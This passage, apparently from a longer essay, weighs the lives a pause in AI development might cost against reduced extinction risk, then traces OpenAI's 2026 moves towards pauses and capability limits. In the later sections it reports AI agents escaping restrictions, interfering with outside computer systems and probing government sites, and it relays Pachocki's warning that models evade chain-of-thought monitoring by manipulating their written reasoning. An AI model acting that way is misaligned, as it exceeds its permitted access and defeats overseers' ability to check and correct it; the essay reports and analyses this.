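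MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) reports an estimate by John Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk that AI and data centres currently produce only about 0.5% of carbon dioxide emissions from energy. They expect this to add perhaps 0.1°C of warming by 2100. They are more worried about economic growth. If AI eventually makes the world economy 25% larger and climate policy stays weak, they expect warming in 2100 to reach 3.6°C instead of 3.3°C. On those assumptions, a pause might lower emissions slightly, though only by postponing growth that most people want. Sterman and Turliuk recommend a carbon price, which would cut emissions without giving up AI.

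Scientists and engineers could keep using AI during a pause, depending on how governments or developers design it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that normally uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% to develop stronger models and 5% for safety research. In one kind of pause, the laboratory uses all its compute to serve customers. In another, it moves the development compute to safety research and still uses 45% to serve customers. In both, a drug company or grid operator can keep using existing models. Halting specialised tools such as Chemistry42 would take a much broader ban than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

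### How many lives a six-month delay would cost

Real death rates can replace the made-up figures in the earlier cost-of-delay sum, though the result is still an illustration, not a forecast. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. Suppose that AI will one day produce a complete cure that reaches every patient instantly, and that a six-month pause delays it by the full six months. The delay would then cost 5 million lives. Among 8.2 billion people, the pause would break even if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 0.06 percentage points, or one in 1,600. In general,

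break-even cut in risk = deaths per year × share that AI prevents × delay in years ÷ population

More cautious assumptions give a much lower figure. If AI would prevent a tenth of cancer deaths and a pause would delay treatments by only half its length, the pause would lead to 250,000 additional deaths. At the other extreme, AI might end death from every cause. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year.

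| Deaths that AI prevents | Delay to the benefit | Lives lost | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of cancer deaths | 3 months | 250,000 | 0.003 points |
| All cancer deaths | 6 months | 5 million | 0.06 points |
| All deaths from any cause | 6 months | 31 million | 0.38 points |

A six-month pause could delay progress by less than six months because developers could keep adding chips. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a laboratory returning from a six-month pause would work about 1.4 times as fast as it would have when the pause began. Gan's equations imply that it would finish 18 months of development about 2.4 months late. This shorter delay would mean less lost time for patients but also less extra time for safety researchers. Bostrom counts a sudden burst of progress after a pause among the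 dangers of pausing.

### Bostrom's and Jones's calculations

Bostrom reaches a conclusion much less friendly to pausing. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and 1,400 years if it succeeds and medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

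(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success adds only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

These limits concern giving up superintelligence for good. For a delay, Bostrom compares the deaths that occur while people wait with how much safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a starting risk of 5% justifies no delay, 20% justifies eight months, and 50% justifies more than nine years.

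The 5% case and the cancer calculation lead to opposite conclusions. Six months of research would lower the risk by about 0.26 percentage points, four times the reduction that would justify delaying a cancer cure. Bostrom would still launch, because in his model success ends almost all deaths at once. He also assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, so waiting six months is as bad as adding 1.25 percentage points of risk.

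That death rate is too high for a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about one person in 130 dies each year. Bostrom gets his higher rate by spreading deaths evenly over the average person's remaining 40 years, although most people alive today are unlikely to die soon. With the actual rate, waiting becomes worthwhile in his model at a starting risk of about 6%, down from about 19%. His advice for the 5% case still holds, but only narrowly, and only if superintelligence ends nearly all deaths as soon as it arrives. Even a superintelligence would need time to make medicines and get them to eight billion people.

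In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely, because researchers could use that time to study the actual system.

The economist Charles Jones also found that medical benefits can justify large risks. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he calculated the highest one-time risk of extinction worth taking for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. With a common assumption about how cautious people are, the limit was 4.9%. It rose to 29% if AI also halved the death rate, because extra income matters less to people as they grow richer, while the value of extra years of life doesn't shrink in the same way.

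Jones compared using AI with never using it, so his 29% is a reason not to stop permanently. He noted that it may be best to delay AI while the risk can still be lowered. His later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on lowering the risk was justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations were given no weight.

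### What the sum leaves out

The cancer sum's largest omission is future generations. Extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a six-month delay would make almost no difference to someone born in 2100. Bostrom deliberately set them aside, and counting them would strengthen the case for a pause that lowers the risk of extinction. The sum also omits other diseases and suffering short of death, which would add to the harm done by a delay. It leaves out AI's smaller harms too, some of which a pause might prevent. And it counts every death equally, although cancer mostly kills older people, who would have fewer years to gain from an ordinary cure.

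A pause may not lower the risk. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Gan's scenario starts from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that full-speed development has a 75% chance of making people permanently lose control of AI. In the scenario, the chance falls to 8% if a laboratory first uses all its compute for safety research and then resumes development, delaying no advance by more than a year. That 67-percentage-point drop is about a thousand times the break-even figure for a cancer cure, although losing control of AI would not necessarily kill everyone.

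In Gan's model, a pause could increase the danger if safety research is unproductive, because the AI systems already in use keep posing a risk every month. Bostrom adds that work might move to less careful developers or to the military. A pause that came too early might also seem pointless afterwards, making people less willing to pause again when it could do more good.

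## Altman's support for slowing down in 2026

In May 2025 Altman asked senators for regulation that would not slow American companies down. By the end of 2026 he wanted a limit on how capable AI could become, and OpenAI had twice stopped some of its own training. Throughout this period he kept promising scientific and medical benefits.

### From an open question to a plan

Six months after that hearing, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) mentioned a slowdown of the whole field. The company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones from 2028. It thought AI would speed up drug development and climate modelling. These promises are smaller than those on Altman's blog, since a better climate model doesn't cut emissions by itself. The forecast was too cautious about mathematics. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman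 Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that AI has since written a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

OpenAI also called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic. It wrote that safety research could help people decide "whether the whole field should slow development" as the field neared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. OpenAI left that question open. It wanted little new regulation for AI about as capable as the systems of the time.

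In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This describes a conditional pause, but he did not say what danger would trigger it or how OpenAI would decide to resume. He expected new science to improve people's lives enormously, but did not mention climate change or cures. He could also imagine times when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", in effect admitting that caution can deprive people of some of AI's benefits.

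Two months later, *Built for broad benefit*, by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed an international organisation that could coordinate action among countries, "including slowing frontier development when needed". But OpenAI's first goal was to build an automated AI researcher, and Altman and Pachocki thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They argued that alignment is a hard research problem and that people will need AI's help to solve it.

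The two plans are in tension. An AI that can do alignment research can probably also do the research behind stronger models, so building it hastens the point at which OpenAI had said the field might need to slow down. But slowing down too early could deprive safety researchers of a tool they are counting on.

Altman and Pachocki compared the benefits of AI with those of electricity. They wrote that average lifespans had risen about 23 years by the end of the twentieth century, partly thanks to advances that electrification made possible. They used the comparison to argue that everyone should have access to AI. A reader could also use it to argue against delay, because towns that got power late also got its benefits late.

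### The July letter and the August pause

At the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published an open letter in favour of pacing, which means slowing frontier development, without a full stop, so that safety work can keep up. Researchers at OpenAI signed it, as did Dario Amodei, chief executive of its competitor Anthropic. According to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*, the signatories wrote that "to realize AI's potential", society "may need the option to buy time". This answers the argument that delay would deprive people of AI's benefits. If a disaster could also deprive them of those benefits, time spent preventing one helps to secure them. Altman was meeting officials in Washington that week, and CBS News listed him among the AI leaders who supported pacing.

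That summer OpenAI also disclosed that its AI agents had escaped their restrictions and interfered with other organisations' computer systems. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra and was pausing some of the work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. It gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

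Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that OpenAI had stopped Astra's reinforcement training for two weeks. In this stage, developers reward a model for good results on tasks. The company also put later training plans on hold for an unspecified time, and its safety lead, Mia Glaese, said it was "very far from everything running back to normal". Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was moving resources to safety. Gan had modelled this kind of pause.

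OpenAI had set out in advance when it would slow down, as Scott Alexander had asked in 2023. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires it to slow down if a model could create unprecedented routes to severe harm. But OpenAI can change this requirement, and Harrison Dupré noted that it was rewriting the framework at the same time.

### "An Alien Mind" and the September pause

On 6 September, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) made the most detailed case for slowing down. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become widespread until developers had common safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce.

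His main worry was that OpenAI was losing its best way to check what its models do. The models work through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and OpenAI reads these steps for signs of bad intentions. It avoids rewarding or punishing the steps, so that training gives a model no direct reason to hide anything in them. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing any reasoning down.

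OpenAI's chief scientist thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was defence, because people will need powerful AI to protect computer systems from other AI and to guard against dangers such as engineered pathogens. He didn't think even this argument justified recklessness. He hoped that AI would also develop new therapies and bring material abundance, but he didn't use cures as an argument for speed. He called safety through the next period of AI progress "by far the most urgent" of OpenAI's three priorities, ahead of delivering scientific benefits.

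Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) covered Pachocki's essay for Axios under the headline *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The headline fits the essay's last paragraphs, but Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He did not think greatly speeding up such research was right for the field as a whole.

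Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, Bloomberg reported on 11 September (summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*, 2026). Two weeks later, the company stopped training its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to "hit pause" again. By the time of the pause, Condon wrote, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown.

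Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared on 24 October, but OpenAI had restarted earlier. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after an 11-day pause. That would put the start of the pause around 20 September, but Condon dates the decision to 25 September, only six days before the restart.

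OpenAI therefore stopped some of its most advanced training for about 20 to 25 days in all, and slowed other plans for longer. Under the earlier calculation's extreme assumption that AI would cure cancer completely, a 25-day delay would result in about 685,000 deaths. The pauses would still have been worthwhile if they lowered the chance of everyone dying by one in 12,000. The actual loss was probably far smaller, since customers could keep using finished models. OpenAI said the September pause had "a real competitive cost", meaning ground lost to other companies, not treatments lost to patients.

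### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed going beyond a pause in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on a limit to how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. They could raise the limit as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

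Altman and Brockman still cited AI's benefits. They wrote that AI was already "helping us find treatments for diseases" and that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They thought AI should give people more power over their lives, and called this "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on superintelligence. In their argument, the treatments are a reason to build AI but not a reason to reject a temporary halt, because the proposal requires a halt when a developer reaches a threshold without the safeguards.

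Such a halt could also last much longer than the six-month pause Altman rejected in 2023, because it would continue until developers had proved their safeguards. Patients would have to wait for any cures that need an AI far beyond the current limit, but not for treatments that existing AI can help find.

In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman had put solving the alignment problem before wide access. He and Brockman now went further, writing that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If that is right, solving alignment would not be enough to justify releasing the most powerful systems.

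Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, called the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits" in a commentary that shares the post's title. His criticism is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that moves only when safeguards improve still binds a developer whose safeguards have not improved. But it is a fair description of the proposal so far, because without a specified limit or anyone to check compliance, nobody could tell whether a company had broken the rule.

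### Perplexity as a yardstick

For the number, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = 1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. At a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. Lower scores are better, so a limit on AI's ability would set a minimum perplexity. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, and call it the loss.

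Pachocki had proposed this measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's scores. Under his proposal, developers would adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until they could understand and monitor their models to an agreed standard. He had written in September that improving pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, helps models do more without written reasoning, so a falling perplexity might warn developers that they will soon be unable to see how their models reach their answers.

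Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores, offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he wrote that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete pacing system would have to compensate for them. He noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss can therefore have very different capabilities, and a company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and make up the difference with more reinforcement learning.

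Pachocki had given a reason to worry about that shift in "An Alien Mind", where he warned that a model with apparently good values can learn to bend them to fit a difficult goal if developers train it hard enough to reach that goal. A limit on perplexity alone could push companies towards the kind of training that he thought put alignment at risk. OpenAI's mention of "other measurements" leaves room to fix this, for instance with a second limit on what models can do after all their training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blog Don't Worry About the Vase also welcomed perplexity as a good candidate for one measure among several.

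### Motives and competitors

Landymore mocked Altman for worrying about the speed of AI while running one of the companies that sets it: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." OpenAI answers that it paused in September, and that without shared rules careful companies fall behind the others. The reply has some force, because if OpenAI stops alone and a less careful company takes the lead, AI may become no safer and arrive hardly any later. But the reply doesn't explain away Pachocki's admission that OpenAI is itself pursuing self-improving AI to keep up.

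Another suspicion is that OpenAI supports slowing down because it is short of chips. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, pointed out that heavy use of Astra had left the company short of compute, and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of compute loses less by slowing its training, and gains if its competitors slow down too. The shortage may have made the policy easier to accept, but the August pause began about a month before this report and followed a warning about hacking. OpenAI also published perplexity scores, which gave competitors a clearer view of its progress and would be an odd way to seek a commercial advantage.

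Siddiqui doubted that the laboratories would easily agree, but by the end of November OpenAI's competitor Anthropic was slowing down voluntarily. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. According to Landymore, he said the delay was not a response to a particular incident.

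It is harder to get governments to agree. Altman urged the UN Security Council in September to adopt shared standards for frontier AI. That same month President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. Altman had made a similar argument at the 2025 hearing. OpenAI's answer is international coordination, but until governments agree to it, the limits apply only to companies that choose to accept them.

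### A reversal or the pause he had already allowed for

Altman's conduct in 2026 looks fairly consistent with what he told the Senate in 2023, when he rejected a pause of fixed length but expected conditional ones. OpenAI paused in August because a model might have crossed a danger threshold, and in September because its safeguards had failed. Both times, it made resuming depend on better protection rather than a set date. The two pauses are some evidence against Alexander's comparison with ExxonMobil, though they lasted only weeks and don't show whether OpenAI would accept a delay of years.

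Altman's testimony at the 2025 hearing is much harder to reconcile with his later support for slowing down. He called a heavy-handed system of prior approval "disastrous" then, and a rule that developers must prove their safeguards before passing a threshold is a kind of prior approval. He might reply that he was objecting to rules for ordinary products, and OpenAI did distinguish between existing AI and superintelligence in November 2025. Even so, he changed his mind about whether regulation should slow companies down. He had asked for regulation that would not, and a year and a half later he was asking for regulation meant to slow them when necessary.

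The change seems to have come from a new judgement about risk. Altman and OpenAI said the dangers had come closer, the condition Altman had set in 2023. They did not withdraw or scale back their medical promises to justify slowing down.

OpenAI moved further on the question of stopping permanently. In 2023 it had cited the benefits as a reason never to do so. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. They still wanted to build it, but they had now named a condition under which they would give up all its benefits, including cures.
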